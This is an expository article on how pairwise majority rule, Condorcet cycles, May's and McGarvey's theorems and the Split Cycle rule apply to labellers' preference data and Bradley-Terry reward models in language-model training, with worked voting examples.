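# Pairwise majority rule over labellers' preferences: when one response defeats another

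## Labellers, responses and the proportions they produce

Pairwise majority rule combines several people's judgements about a set of options, such as candidates in an election, by comparing the options two at a time. One option defeats another if more than half of the people who choose between the two prefer it. In language model training, the options are different responses to the same prompt, and the voters are labellers, who read two or more responses and say which is better. Labellers are people hired by a developer, or other language models used in their place.

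Developers collect these judgements because nobody can write a formula for what makes a response good. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an introduction to that method, describes preference data as the proxy that developers use instead. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) points out that people recognise acceptable behaviour far more easily than they can state rules for it. Labellers can therefore compare responses without having to state such rules.

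Standard reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has three stages. The developer first fine-tunes a pretrained language model on examples of good responses. Labellers then compare responses, and the developer uses their comparisons to train a reward model, which assigns a single number to each response to a prompt. Finally, the developer adjusts the language model so that its responses receive higher numbers, with a penalty for moving too far from the first-stage model. The labellers' comparisons therefore affect the final model only through the reward model.

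### How comparisons become training data

Each data point is usually a triple of a prompt, the response the labeller chose and the response the labeller rejected. Labellers have not always compared just two responses. *The Alignment Ceiling* (2023) lists the formats used in early papers, which include picking the best of a group of responses (2019), ranking a group (2022) and choosing between two (2022).

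*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes the best-documented case of ranking, OpenAI's InstructGPT. The researchers hired about 40 contractors as labellers. For each prompt, a labeller ranked between four and nine responses, and the researchers split the ranking into all its pairs. A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so four responses yield six comparisons and nine yield 36. Ranking therefore gathers comparisons quickly, but comparisons from the same ranking are strongly correlated. When the researchers shuffled all the comparisons into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, so they processed all the pairs from a prompt together instead. The reward-model dataset had 33,000 training prompts.

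Anthropic's procedure of the same year used single pairs. A labeller chatted with the model, saw two possible replies at each of the model's turns, and picked one to continue with, according to *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025), a survey of what large developers have published about their alignment data. Labellers could also record how strongly they preferred the reply they picked. The researchers discarded comparisons with the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally. About 160,000 of these comparisons are public.

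Much less is known about what the same companies do now. Chalkidis went through the documentation of six model families up to GPT-5 (August 2025). He found that the GPT-4 report briefly repeats the InstructGPT procedure, but found no further description of it in OpenAI's later documents. Anthropic's documents for Claude 3 and Claude 4 mention workers from outside platforms who select preferred outputs. Google's first Gemini report mentions "relative preferences over candidate responses" but doesn't give the amount of data. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (August 2026) still treats pairwise comparison as a common format, on the grounds that it is simple and fits naturally with probabilistic models of choice.

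In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) released a public dataset from the chip company NVIDIA with 40,476 pairs of responses, each pair from two different models answering the same prompt. Three to five people independently judged each pair on a six-step scale from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", with a separate option for pairs in which neither response was valid. The team kept only the three labels that agreed most closely and discarded the pair if even those lay more than two steps apart on the numerical scale. They then averaged the three labels and rounded to a whole number. Pairs that came out at zero stayed in the release, but the team did not train reward models on them.

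This cleaning changes the votes. Suppose five labellers give a pair the scores +2, +2, +1, −2 and −3, where a positive score favours the second response. The raw vote is 3 to 2, but after the filter it is 3 to 0. If there are only three labellers, with scores of −1, −1 and +1, two of them favour the first response, yet the average rounds to zero and the pair is dropped from training. So a "preference" in a published dataset may differ from the labellers' raw vote.

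MultiPref, another public dataset, keeps the individual labels. According to *Whose Gold?* (2026), it contains 10,461 comparisons, and two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each one. The same paper calls such datasets scarce and contrasts them with PRISM, where one participant rates each conversation, so no two people judge the same item. Many researchers also regard one label per comparison as normal. For an experiment with MultiPref, *ResponseRank* (2025) reports drawing one of the four labels at random "to simulate typical RLHF data collection".

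Some labellers are AI models. Wang and colleagues note that two widely used datasets of 2023, UltraFeedback and Nectar, took their judgements from GPT-4, and they warn that GPT-4 tends to favour its own responses and those of models trained to answer like it. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), language models label pairs under human guidance, partly because human annotators may lack expertise in the mathematics or code they have to judge. For one dataset, *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) treats each of several reward models as a voter. Whether a model's vote deserves the same standing as a person's is debatable, but the definitions below apply to both.

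### Profiles, proportions and margins

One prompt has n responses, which m labellers compare or rank. The preference profile for that prompt is the collection of all the labellers' comparisons or rankings. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) separates two cases.

In a complete profile, every labeller ranks all n responses from best to worst, so a labeller who ranks y1 above y2 and y2 above y3 also ranks y1 above y3. This is the classical setting of voting theory, and most textbook examples use it.

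In the second case, which Xiao and colleagues call a generalised profile, some labellers may not have judged every pair, and a single labeller's choices may form a cycle. A person who sees three pairs on three different days might well choose y1 over y2, y2 over y3, and y3 over y1 without noticing. Most real training data are like this or sparser. In HelpSteer3-Preference, each prompt has only two responses, so its profile is a handful of votes on one pair.

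From either kind of profile one can compute how often labellers prefer one response to another. Let N(y, y') be the number of labellers who prefer y to y'. The pairwise proportion is the share of the comparisons between the two responses in which y ranks higher:

P(y ≻ y') = N(y, y') / (N(y, y') + N(y', y))

The symbol ≻ means "is preferred to". The denominator is the number of labellers who judged this pair, which in a complete profile is all of them. In an incomplete profile, P(y1 ≻ y2) and P(y2 ≻ y3) may come from entirely different people, and a pair that nobody judged has no proportion. With four labels and no ties, as for many pairs in MultiPref, the proportion can only be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. Xiao and colleagues observe that in practice a comparison usually has at most one labeller, which leaves 0 and 1 as the only possible proportions.

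Halpern and colleagues instead use P for the probability that a labeller drawn at random from the whole target population prefers y to y'. The share in the data estimates that probability. The estimate can be poor when there are few labellers, or when the people a developer hires differ from the people whose views are supposed to count.

The formula above leaves out ties, so P(y ≻ y') and P(y' ≻ y) always add up to 1. Chalkidis reports that Ouyang and colleagues encouraged ties between responses of similar quality in their instructions, then dropped the tied pairs before training. Halpern and colleagues mention another option, counting a tie as half a vote for each side. How ties are handled can matter, since about 26% of the MultiPref labels in the *ResponseRank* experiments are ties.

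The margin of y over y' is the difference between the two proportions, P(y ≻ y') − P(y' ≻ y). Without ties this equals 2P(y ≻ y') − 1, so it runs from −1, when every labeller prefers y', to 1, when every labeller prefers y. One can also state the margin in votes, as N(y, y') − N(y', y). A 3-to-1 split and a 30-to-10 split both have a margin of 0.5 in proportions, but their margins in votes are 2 and 20. If every labeller judges every pair, the margin in votes is always m times the margin in proportions.

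### The reward model and the Bradley-Terry formula

A reward model is a function r that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number. It is usually a language model with its final layer replaced so that it outputs a score instead of predicting the next word. Because its input includes the response's text, it can score responses that no labeller has seen, which the last stage of training depends on.

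Labellers never supply the numbers themselves. To get from comparisons to numbers, developers need an assumption about how the two are related, and the common choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. For a fixed prompt it reads:

P(y ≻ y') = exp(r(y)) / (exp(r(y)) + exp(r(y'))) = σ(r(y) − r(y'))

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)), which rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at t = 0. One way to read the formula is that each response has a fixed reward and each judgement adds random noise to it, so the better response usually wins.

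If two responses have rewards 2 and 1, the gap is 1 and σ(1) is about 0.73, so under the model a labeller prefers the first response about 73% of the time. Rewards of 12 and 11 would give the same proportion, because only the gap matters. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, and Ouyang and colleagues set it by shifting all rewards so that their labellers' demonstrations scored 0 on average.

Training runs this calculation backwards. The comparisons are known and the rewards are not, so the developer looks for the rewards under which the observed comparisons are most probable. If the comparisons are independent, the probability of the whole dataset is the product of the probabilities of its comparisons. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and a change of sign turns the search for a maximum into the search for a minimum. The result is the Bradley-Terry loss:

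Loss = − Σ log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

The sum runs over all triples in the dataset, where x is the prompt, y⁺ the chosen response and y⁻ the rejected one. In the example, a labeller who chooses the response with reward 2 adds −log 0.73, or about 0.31, to the loss, and one who chooses the other response adds about 1.31. The optimiser lowers the total by widening reward gaps that match the labels and narrowing or reversing those that do not. When labellers disagree about a pair, widening the gap lowers the loss terms for some labels and raises them for others, so the fitted rewards are a compromise between them.

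### Disagreement as a problem of social choice

Labellers often disagree. The contractors who labelled InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. The usual statistical reading treats disagreement as noise around a common truth, so that one response really is better and some labellers got it wrong. That is reasonable for a sum with a right answer, but much less so for a question about politics or about how blunt advice should be, where two careful people may want different things. Halpern and colleagues argue that in such cases reward modelling is no longer only estimation, because it collapses conflicting judgements into one collective preference and so decides whose judgement prevails. Social choice theory is the mathematical study of such decisions. *Aggregation*, a chapter of a Stanford textbook on machine learning from human preferences, distinguishes a social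 choice function, which picks one winner from everyone's rankings, from a social welfare function, which combines those rankings into a ranking for the group. If responses are the candidates and labellers are the voters, fitting a reward resembles a social welfare function, because it turns a preference profile into a ranking of the responses by their rewards. Voting theorists have long tested such rules by writing down properties that a good rule should have and checking which rules have them, and the same tests apply to a reward model.

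### Five labellers and three responses

The running example is a small profile from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025), where five people rank the colours red, blue and green. Here the people are labellers, and the colours are responses A, B and C, in that order. Two labellers rank A first, C second and B third. The other three rank B first, A second and C third.

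| Labellers | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | A | C | B |
| 3 | B | A | C |

The profile is complete because every labeller ranks all three responses. Each ranking contains three pairs, so the profile yields fifteen comparisons. A training file would store these as fifteen lines, each with one chosen and one rejected response. The votes for each pair are as follows.

| Pair | Votes | Proportion | Margin | Margin in votes |
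|---|---|---|---|---|
| B over A | 3 to 2 | P(B ≻ A) = 0.6 | 0.2 | 1 |
| B over C | 3 to 2 | P(B ≻ C) = 0.6 | 0.2 | 1 |
| A over C | 5 to 0 | P(A ≻ C) = 1 | 1 | 5 |

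## When one response defeats another

Xiao and colleagues say that y defeats y' under the pairwise majority rule if P(y ≻ y') is more than 0.5. The proportions P(y ≻ y') and P(y' ≻ y) add up to 1, so two responses can never defeat each other. In the five-labeller example, B defeats A and C, and A defeats C. The size of the majority doesn't matter, so B's 3-to-2 majority over A and A's 5-to-0 majority over C each count as one defeat.

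### Ties, missing pairs and uneven data

When labellers split evenly, both proportions equal 0.5 and neither response defeats the other. An even split is impossible if an odd number of labellers judge the pair and each picks a side. In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) assume for parts of their analysis that no pair ties, partly because a more precise comparison could always break a tie. This assumption is reasonable for a large population, where an exact split would be a coincidence, but less so for a dataset with four labels per pair. If four labellers each have an independent 60% chance of preferring y, they split 2 to 2 about 35% of the time.

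Labellers may also call two responses equal. Suppose two labellers prefer y, one prefers y' and two see no difference. Dropping the two ties gives y a proportion of 2/3, and counting each tie as half a vote for each side gives 3/5. Either way y defeats y'. The two methods always agree on which response wins, because under both, y defeats y' exactly when more labellers prefer y than prefer y'. Xiao and colleagues leave ties out for simplicity and remark that one could resolve them arbitrarily. That is riskier with so few labels, because y' would defeat y by 3 to 2 if both ties became votes for y'.

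If nobody has compared two responses, there is no proportion, so again neither defeats the other. A list of defeats doesn't distinguish such a pair from a tie, but only a tie is evidence that labellers are evenly divided. One can't infer the missing result from other defeats, because even if y1 defeats y2 and y2 defeats y3, most labellers may prefer y3 to y1. Voting theorists call this the Condorcet paradox.

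Pairs can also differ in how many labellers judged them. If a single labeller compares y1 with y2 and prefers y1, then P(y1 ≻ y2) = 1. If a thousand labellers compare y2 with y3 and 501 prefer y2, then P(y2 ≻ y3) = 0.501. The definition treats both equally as defeats. Reward fitting gives the second pair more weight, because the Bradley-Terry loss has one term for every comparison and that pair contributes a thousand. According to Xiao and colleagues, Noothigattu and colleagues (2020) used this difference in an early counterexample, where fitted rewards contradict a ranking that the majorities support.

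The result also depends on who judges which pair. Suppose two labellers rank three responses y1, y2, y3 and a third ranks them y3, y1, y2. If everyone judges every pair, y1 defeats y2 by 3 to 0, y1 defeats y3 by 2 to 1, and y2 defeats y3 by 2 to 1. Now suppose the developer buys only one label per pair. One of the first two labellers compares y1 with y2 and picks y1, the other compares y2 with y3 and picks y2, and the third compares y3 with y1 and picks y3. These labels form a cycle because of how the developer assigned the pairs, even though y1 defeats both other responses under the labellers' full rankings. Xiao and colleagues point out that any cycle can arise with one label per pair, whether the labels come from one person or from several.

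### May's theorem and the threshold of one half

The standard argument for setting the threshold at one half is a theorem about choices between two options, which May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, proved. Hansen (2009), in *Kenneth O. May*, a set of lecture slides, restates it in simple notation. Each labeller's judgement of x and y is a number: 1 for preferring x, −1 for preferring y, and 0 for indifference. A rule turns the list of judgements into a group result, which is also 1, −1 or 0. May imposed four conditions on the rule:

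- Decisiveness: every possible list of judgements leads to exactly one result.
- Anonymity: if labellers swap judgements with each other, the result stays the same.
- Neutrality: if every labeller switches sides, the result switches sides too.
- Positive responsiveness: if the result is a tie or a win for x, and one labeller then moves towards x, x wins.

Majority rule meets all four conditions, and May showed that no other rule does. Anonymity means the result can depend only on how many labellers chose 1, 0 and −1. Suppose equal numbers prefer x and y, and the rule picks x. If every labeller switches sides, neutrality requires the rule to pick y. But the switch leaves the counts unchanged, so the rule must also pick x, a contradiction. Equal numbers must therefore produce a tie.

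Suppose that x leads by one vote. If one of x's supporters became indifferent, the votes would be equal and the result would be a tie. When that labeller moves back to x, positive responsiveness makes x the winner. The same argument applies each time x's lead grows by one vote, so x wins whenever it leads. By neutrality, y also wins whenever it leads.

Each condition excludes something a developer might want to do. Counting an expert's label twice violates anonymity, though it may be sensible when the response is a proof or code. Keeping the current model's response unless two-thirds of labellers prefer the new one violates neutrality. Throwing out disputed pairs, as the HelpSteer3-Preference team did with the most widely scattered labels, violates decisiveness because it leaves some lists without a result. Requiring unanimity violates positive responsiveness, since one labeller's change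 of mind usually can't break a tie. For each condition, Hansen gives a rule of this kind that violates only that condition, so none of the four is redundant.

The theorem therefore supports majority rule when labellers deserve equal weight and there is no prior reason to favour either response. The rule counts only which response each labeller prefers, so a labeller who finds y' dangerous and one who finds it slightly wordy each contribute one vote for y.

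May thought that a group's choices from larger sets could be built up from its choices between pairs. The economist Kenneth Arrow, whom Hansen quotes, objected that this would work only if the group's preferences were transitive, meaning that whenever x is ahead of y and y is ahead of z, x is also ahead of z. Arrow added that, with more than two options, other methods also satisfy May's conditions, including counting first places and adding up ranks. May's theorem therefore supports each defeat on its own but doesn't guarantee that several defeats together will be transitive.

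A developer could instead set the threshold higher. *On the Robustness of Majority Rule* mentions a family of such rules, in which two options count as equal unless some proportion of voters above one half, such as two-thirds, prefers one of them. It classes these rules as anonymous and neutral, like majority rule, but they lack positive responsiveness. In the five-labeller example, a two-thirds threshold removes B's defeats of A and C, because 0.6 is below two-thirds, and leaves only A's defeat of C. B then counts as equal to both A and C, even though A defeats C. A higher threshold prevents thin majorities from deciding a pair, but it leaves more pairs undecided and prevents cycles only if it is very high.

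### Independence from other responses

The proportion P(y ≻ y') is calculated from only two counts, N(y, y') and N(y', y), so whether y defeats y' depends only on the comparisons between them. Suppose that the three labellers who ranked B, A, C now rank B, C, A. C then defeats A by 3 to 2, where A used to win 5 to 0. B still defeats both by 3 to 2, because nobody has changed how they rank B against A or C. Adding or removing a response would also leave the defeats among the other responses unchanged.

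Arrow called this property independence of irrelevant alternatives and made it a condition of his impossibility theorem. Holliday and Pacuit (2020), in *Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections*, state it for two elections. If each voter ranks x and y the same way in both, and x defeats y in one, then x must defeat y in the other. Pairwise majority rule satisfies this automatically, but the Borda score does not, because it adds up a response's proportions against all the others.

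Pairwise majority rule counts only labellers' judgements of the two responses being compared, so a third response can affect whether one defeats the other only by changing those judgements. This can happen because a labeller who ranks nine responses side by side might judge two of them differently than if they saw only those two.

### Rankings, Condorcet winners and cycles

One can draw a majority relation as a diagram with an arrow from each response to every response it defeats. If no pair is tied or missing, exactly one arrow connects each pair, and the diagram is called a tournament. Three responses form three pairs, so there are eight possible tournaments. Six are rankings, in which one response defeats the other two and a second defeats the third. The other two are cycles, one in each direction. With four responses, only 24 of the 64 possible tournaments are rankings. These counts don't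 show how often cycles occur in real data.

In the five-labeller example, the arrows form the ranking B, A, C, so B is the Condorcet winner, the response that defeats every other. There can be at most one Condorcet winner, since two would have to defeat each other. Some definitions are looser. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* requires only that the winner beat "or at least" tie with every other option, so if two labellers disagree about the only two responses, both are winners.

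A Condorcet winner doesn't always win an election. In the 2009 mayoral election in Burlington, Vermont, voters ranked the candidates. Holliday and Pacuit report that majorities preferred Andy Montroll to each of his rivals, but Bob Kiss won under the instant-runoff rule, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate whom the fewest voters rank first.

Sometimes no Condorcet winner exists. The Condorcet paradox needs only three labellers, each with a perfectly consistent ranking.

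| Labeller | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | y1 | y2 | y3 |
| 2 | y2 | y3 | y1 |
| 3 | y3 | y1 | y2 |

Labellers 1 and 3 prefer y1 to y2, so P(y1 ≻ y2) = 2/3. Labellers 1 and 2 prefer y2 to y3, so P(y2 ≻ y3) = 2/3. Labellers 2 and 3 prefer y3 to y1, so P(y3 ≻ y1) = 2/3. Each response therefore defeats one of the others and loses to the other. No set of rewards can reproduce all three defeats, since y1 would need a higher reward than y2, y2 than y3, and y3 than y1.

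If everyone ranks all the responses, defeats can form a cycle with three labellers but not with fewer. With two labellers, y defeats y' only when both prefer y to y'. If both prefer y1 to y2 and y2 to y3, both must prefer y1 to y3, so the defeats can't form a cycle.

A cycle does not rule out a Condorcet winner. Liu and colleagues give an example with four responses. Each entry in the table is the proportion of labellers who prefer the response on the left to the response at the top.

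| | y1 | y2 | y3 | y4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y1 | – | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| y2 | 0.49 | – | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| y3 | 0.54 | 0.49 | – | 0.49 |
| y4 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.51 | – |

Here y1 defeats y2, y2 defeats y3, and y3 defeats y1, so these three form a cycle. But y4 defeats all of them and is the Condorcet winner. A developer who wanted only the best response could ignore the cycle, but if they wanted a reward for every response, the rewards for y1, y2 and y3 would contradict at least one majority.

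### The Smith set

When there is no Condorcet winner, a group of responses may still defeat all the others. In voting theory, the Smith set is the smallest non-empty set of responses in which every member defeats every response outside the set. If there is a Condorcet winner, the Smith set contains only that response. In the three-labeller paradox, it contains all three responses. If all three labellers ranked a fourth response last, that response would be outside the set.

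A set of responses is dominant if each of its members defeats every response outside it. There is always exactly one smallest dominant set, because the set of all responses is dominant (nothing lies outside it) and, of any two dominant sets, one contains the other. If neither contained the other, some response s would be in only the first set and some response t in only the second. Then s and t would have to defeat each other, which is impossible.

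If no pair ties, the Smith set can't have exactly two members, because one of them would defeat the other and everything outside the set, which would make it the Condorcet winner and the only member. Without ties, a Smith set of three or more must contain a cycle, since otherwise its members would form a ranking and the top response alone would be the Smith set. With ties, the Smith set can have two members. For example, if y1 and y2 tie and each defeats y3, the Smith set is y1 and y2.

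One can also sort the responses into layers by removing the Smith set, finding the Smith set of what remains, and repeating. In the table from Liu and colleagues, the top layer is y4 and the next is y1, y2 and y3. Every response defeats everything in the layers beneath it, so no cycle can include responses from different layers. The defeats therefore always rank the layers, even when they do not rank all the responses.

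### Longer cycles and three-response cycles

A cycle can have any length from three up. Liu and colleagues show that, without ties, any set of responses that contains a cycle also contains a cycle of three. To prove this, suppose the shortest cycle in the set has four or more responses, in which y1 defeats y2, y2 defeats y3, and so on until the last response defeats y1. If y3 defeats y1, then y1, y2 and y3 form a cycle of three. If y1 defeats y3, leaving out y2 gives a cycle with one response fewer. Either way there is a cycle shorter than the shortest one, which is impossible, so the shortest cycle must have three responses.

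Checking every group of three is therefore enough to show whether the defeats form a ranking. Nine responses contain 84 such groups, but one can count the cycles without checking each group. In any group of three without a cycle, exactly one response defeats the other two. A response that defeats w others does this in w(w − 1)/2 groups. The number of three-response cycles is the total number of groups minus the sum of these numbers over all the responses. The table from Liu and colleagues has four groups. Since y4 defeats three responses, it defeats both others in three groups. The remaining responses defeat only one each and add nothing to the sum, so there is one cycle.

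The result fails when there are ties. Suppose four labellers rank four responses, and each ranking after the first is the previous one with its top response moved to the bottom.

| Labeller | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | y1 | y2 | y3 | y4 |
| 2 | y2 | y3 | y4 | y1 |
| 3 | y3 | y4 | y1 | y2 |
| 4 | y4 | y1 | y2 | y3 |

Response y1 defeats y2, y2 defeats y3, y3 defeats y4, and y4 defeats y1, each by 3 votes to 1, so the four responses form a cycle. No three of them do, because any three include either y1 and y3 or y2 and y4, and the labellers split 2 to 2 on both of those pairs. A fifth labeller who ranks the responses y1, y2, y3, y4 breaks both ties. Then y1 defeats y3 by 3 to 2, and y1, y3 and y4 form a cycle. When each pair has an even number of labels, checking only groups of three can miss a longer cycle unless ties are broken first.

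The same example shows how high a threshold would have to be to prevent cycles. A labeller with a consistent ranking can agree with at most k − 1 of the k defeats in a cycle, because agreeing with all of them would make the ranking circular. If every labeller ranks every response, the proportions of labellers who agree with each defeat add up to at most k − 1, so at least one proportion is no larger than (k − 1)/k. This limit is 2/3 for a cycle of three and 3/4 for a cycle of four, and the two examples reach these limits. To exclude every cycle among nine responses, a developer would have to require a majority of more than 8/9, which with five labellers means a unanimous vote.

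### McGarvey's theorem

In 1953 David McGarvey proved that for any pattern of defeats and ties among responses, there is a group of labellers whose majorities produce it, each with a complete and consistent ranking of the responses.

The construction uses two labellers for each arrow. Suppose the diagram has an arrow from a to b, and the other responses are c1, ..., ck. From best to worst, one labeller ranks the responses a, b, c1, ..., ck, and the other ranks them ck, ..., c1, a, b. Both prefer a to b. They disagree on every other pair, because one puts a and b above the rest and the other puts them below, and they rank c1, ..., ck in opposite orders. Their votes on those pairs cancel, so together they add the arrow from a to b without changing the margin on any other pair. Repeating this for every arrow builds the whole diagram. For a tied pair, *Manipulation Can Be Hard in Tractable Voting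 Systems Even for Constant-Sized Coalitions* (2011) gives two exactly opposite rankings, which cancel on every pair.

For the cycle y1 over y2, y2 over y3 and y3 over y1, the construction gives six labellers:

| Arrow | One labeller | The other labeller |
|---|---|---|
| y1 defeats y2 | y1, y2, y3 | y3, y1, y2 |
| y2 defeats y3 | y2, y3, y1 | y1, y2, y3 |
| y3 defeats y1 | y3, y1, y2 | y2, y3, y1 |

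Each ranking from the Condorcet paradox appears twice, and each defeat is by 4 votes to 2. With more responses, the majorities become narrower. If no pair ties, n responses need n(n − 1) labellers, and the winner of each pair gets only one vote more than half. Nine responses need 72 labellers, who split 37 to 35 on every pair.

McGarvey's construction uses far more labellers than necessary. Richard Stearns reduced the number in 1959, to n according to *What majority decisions are possible with possible abstaining* (2010) and to n + 2 according to *Tournaments determined by three and five voters* (2026). In 1964, Paul Erdős and Leo Moser reduced it to a constant multiple of n/log n, and a counting argument shows that no construction can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

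Computer searches have given more exact answers for small numbers of labellers. Three labellers can produce every tie-free pattern on up to seven responses, but not every one on eight. Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan (2026), in *Tournaments not inducible by five voters*, found that five labellers can produce every such pattern on up to twelve responses, but can't produce some patterns on 22. Another pattern they can't produce has 23 responses, each of which defeats eleven others. An earlier search by another group had run for six weeks without settling whether five labellers could produce that pattern. OpenAI's contractors for InstructGPT ranked at most nine responses per prompt, so five people ranking the same nine could produce any tie-free pattern of defeats.

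These limits apply when every labeller ranks every response. If a different labeller judges each pair, any pattern is possible from the start.

The size of the majorities, like their direction, is almost unrestricted. If m labellers rank all the responses and N of them prefer y to y', the margin in votes is N − (m − N), or 2N − m. This is odd when m is odd and even when m is even, so the margins must be all odd or all even, with a tie counting as zero. Bernard Debord proved in 1987 that this is the only restriction. *Impossibility theorems involving weakenings of expansion consistency and resoluteness in voting* (2022) reviews his construction, which extends McGarvey's. For even margins, the construction repeats McGarvey's two rankings for each pair until the margin is large enough. For odd margins, it starts with a single labeller, whose ranking gives every pair a margin of one vote, and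 makes up the differences in the same way.

Debord's method shows that the table from Liu and colleagues could come from exactly 100 consistent labellers. Its six margins, out of 100 votes, are 2, 2, 8, 6, 4 and 2. McGarvey's rankings produce these margins with 24 labellers, and the other 76 can be 38 pairs with opposite rankings, whose votes cancel out.

A cycle in the majorities is therefore no evidence that any labeller was careless or inconsistent, since it may come from people who hold coherent but different views. A majority ranking also doesn't show that the labellers agree, because a ranking, like a cycle, can be decided by a single vote on each pair.

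### Holliday and Pacuit's stricter meaning of "defeat"

Some voting theorists use "defeat" more narrowly. Holliday and Pacuit say that x is "majority preferred" to y where Xiao and colleagues say that x defeats y. For Holliday and Pacuit, a defeat requires a majority, but not every majority is a defeat, because if every majority counted, a cycle could leave no undefeated candidate to elect. They use a rule called Split Cycle, which discards every majority that has the smallest margin, or ties for it, in at least one majority cycle. The remaining majorities are defeats.

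Take nine labellers and four responses.

| Labellers | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | y4 | y1 | y2 | y3 |
| 3 | y2 | y3 | y1 | y4 |
| 2 | y3 | y1 | y2 | y4 |

These rankings give six majorities. Four of them are by 5 votes to 4, and Split Cycle discards only one of those four.

| Majority | Votes | Margin in votes | In a cycle? | Defeat under Split Cycle? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
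| y1 over y2 | 6 to 3 | 3 | yes | yes |
| y2 over y3 | 7 to 2 | 5 | yes | yes |
| y3 over y1 | 5 to 4 | 1 | yes | no |
| y1 over y4 | 5 to 4 | 1 | no | yes |
| y2 over y4 | 5 to 4 | 1 | no | yes |
| y3 over y4 | 5 to 4 | 1 | no | yes |

The only cycle is y1 over y2, y2 over y3 and y3 over y1. Split Cycle discards y3's majority over y1 because its margin of 1 is the smallest in the cycle. y3's majority over y4 also has a margin of 1, but it stays because it belongs to no cycle. Under plain majority rule, y1, y2 and y3 each lose to another response, and together they form the Smith set. Under Split Cycle, y1 is undefeated, but it doesn't defeat y3, since most labellers still prefer y3 to y1.

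Split Cycle always leaves at least one response undefeated. If every response were defeated, one could follow the defeats backwards until a response repeated, forming a cycle. Every defeat in that cycle would need a margin above the cycle's smallest margin, which is impossible. Several responses can be undefeated. In the three-labeller Condorcet paradox, all the margins are equal, so Split Cycle discards all three majorities and leaves all three responses undefeated.

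Under Split Cycle, unlike plain majority rule, whether one response defeats another can depend on the other responses. If the developer removed y2 from the example, the cycle would disappear and y3 would defeat y1 by 5 to 4 under Split Cycle too. With y2 present, y3 does not defeat y1, even though the nine judgements between them are the same. Holliday and Pacuit accept this and replace Arrow's condition with a weaker one, Coherent IIA, under which new or stronger cycles involving two candidates can remove a defeat between them but never reverse it.

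Holliday and Pacuit proved that Split Cycle keeps the most defeats of all the rules that satisfy Coherent IIA and five other standard conditions. *An Axiomatic Characterization of Split Cycle* (Ding, Holliday and Pacuit, 2022) added two conditions and showed that only Split Cycle satisfies all eight. One of the added conditions is that a majority preference outside every cycle must always count as a defeat. So when there are no cycles, the strict and plain meanings of "defeat" are the same.

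## What a single reward can and cannot represent

A reward model gives each response one number, and these numbers can "represent" labellers' preferences in two senses. They can match the order set by the majorities, so that a response always gets a higher reward than any response it defeats. They can also reproduce the proportions, so that when 60% of labellers prefer one response to another, the Bradley-Terry formula returns 0.6 from the gap between their rewards. Liu and colleagues use "represent" for the order, while Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, use "representable" for the proportions. A reward can get the order right without reproducing the proportions. Both matter to a developer, because the order determines which response scores highest, and the size of the gaps determines how much differences in reward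 count against the penalty in the last stage of RLHF.

### Ordering the responses as the majorities do

Liu and colleagues say that a reward captures the labellers' preferences if P(y ≻ y') > 1/2 always implies r(y) > r(y'). They ask nothing else of the reward. Rewards of 3, 2 and 1 do as well as rewards of 100, 1 and 0, and a narrow majority may have a wider gap than a unanimous one. Because the requirement is so weak, any table of proportions that fails it also lies beyond the Bradley-Terry model and every other model in which the preferred response has the higher reward. Their Theorem 2.1, in a paper accepted by the *Annals of Statistics*, settles when such a reward exists:

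If no pair of responses ties, some reward captures the preferences if and only if there is no majority cycle.

The earlier point about the Condorcet paradox extends to majority cycles of any length. No single reward can represent such a cycle, because it would have to satisfy r(y1) > r(y2) > ... > r(yk) > r(y1), which is impossible.

For the other direction, suppose there is no cycle. We first arrange the responses in a line so that each one defeats the next, which is possible whenever there are no ties. We build the line by starting with one response and inserting the others one at a time. Each new response goes directly in front of the first response in the line that it defeats, or at the end if it defeats none. Because there are no ties, every response ahead of the new one defeats it, so each response in the line still defeats the next.

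Each response in the finished line defeats every response behind it. If a later response y' defeated an earlier response y, following the line from y to y' and then returning to y would form a cycle, but there are no cycles. Any rewards that decrease along the line therefore capture the preferences. One simple choice is to set each response's reward to the number of responses it defeats. In the five-labeller example, B defeats two responses, A defeats one and C defeats none, so rewards of 2, 1 and 0 work.

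Ties affect whether a single reward can represent majority rule only if tied responses must have equal rewards. The definition puts no condition on a tied pair, and without a cycle there is always an undefeated response. One can give that response the highest reward, then repeat the step with the remaining responses, using a lower reward each time. But suppose one labeller ranks three responses y1, y2, y3 from best to worst, and another ranks them y3, y1, y2. Both prefer y1 to y2, and they split on the other two pairs. If tied responses had to have equal rewards, y1 and y2 would both have the same reward as y3, although y1 defeats y2.

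The theorem also counts a reward as a failure if it contradicts even one majority out of thirty-six. In the four-response table from Liu and colleagues, a reward that ranks the responses y4, y3, y1, y2 fails in this sense, even though it puts the Condorcet winner first and contradicts only the 51% majority that prefers y2 to y3.

### How this differs from Arrow's theorem

Papers on reward models often cite Arrow's impossibility theorem for the same point. For example, *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) cites Arrow among others for the claim that no reward can consistently combine comparisons that contain a cycle. Arrow's theorem is a different result, and the one-line argument above is enough to prove the claim.

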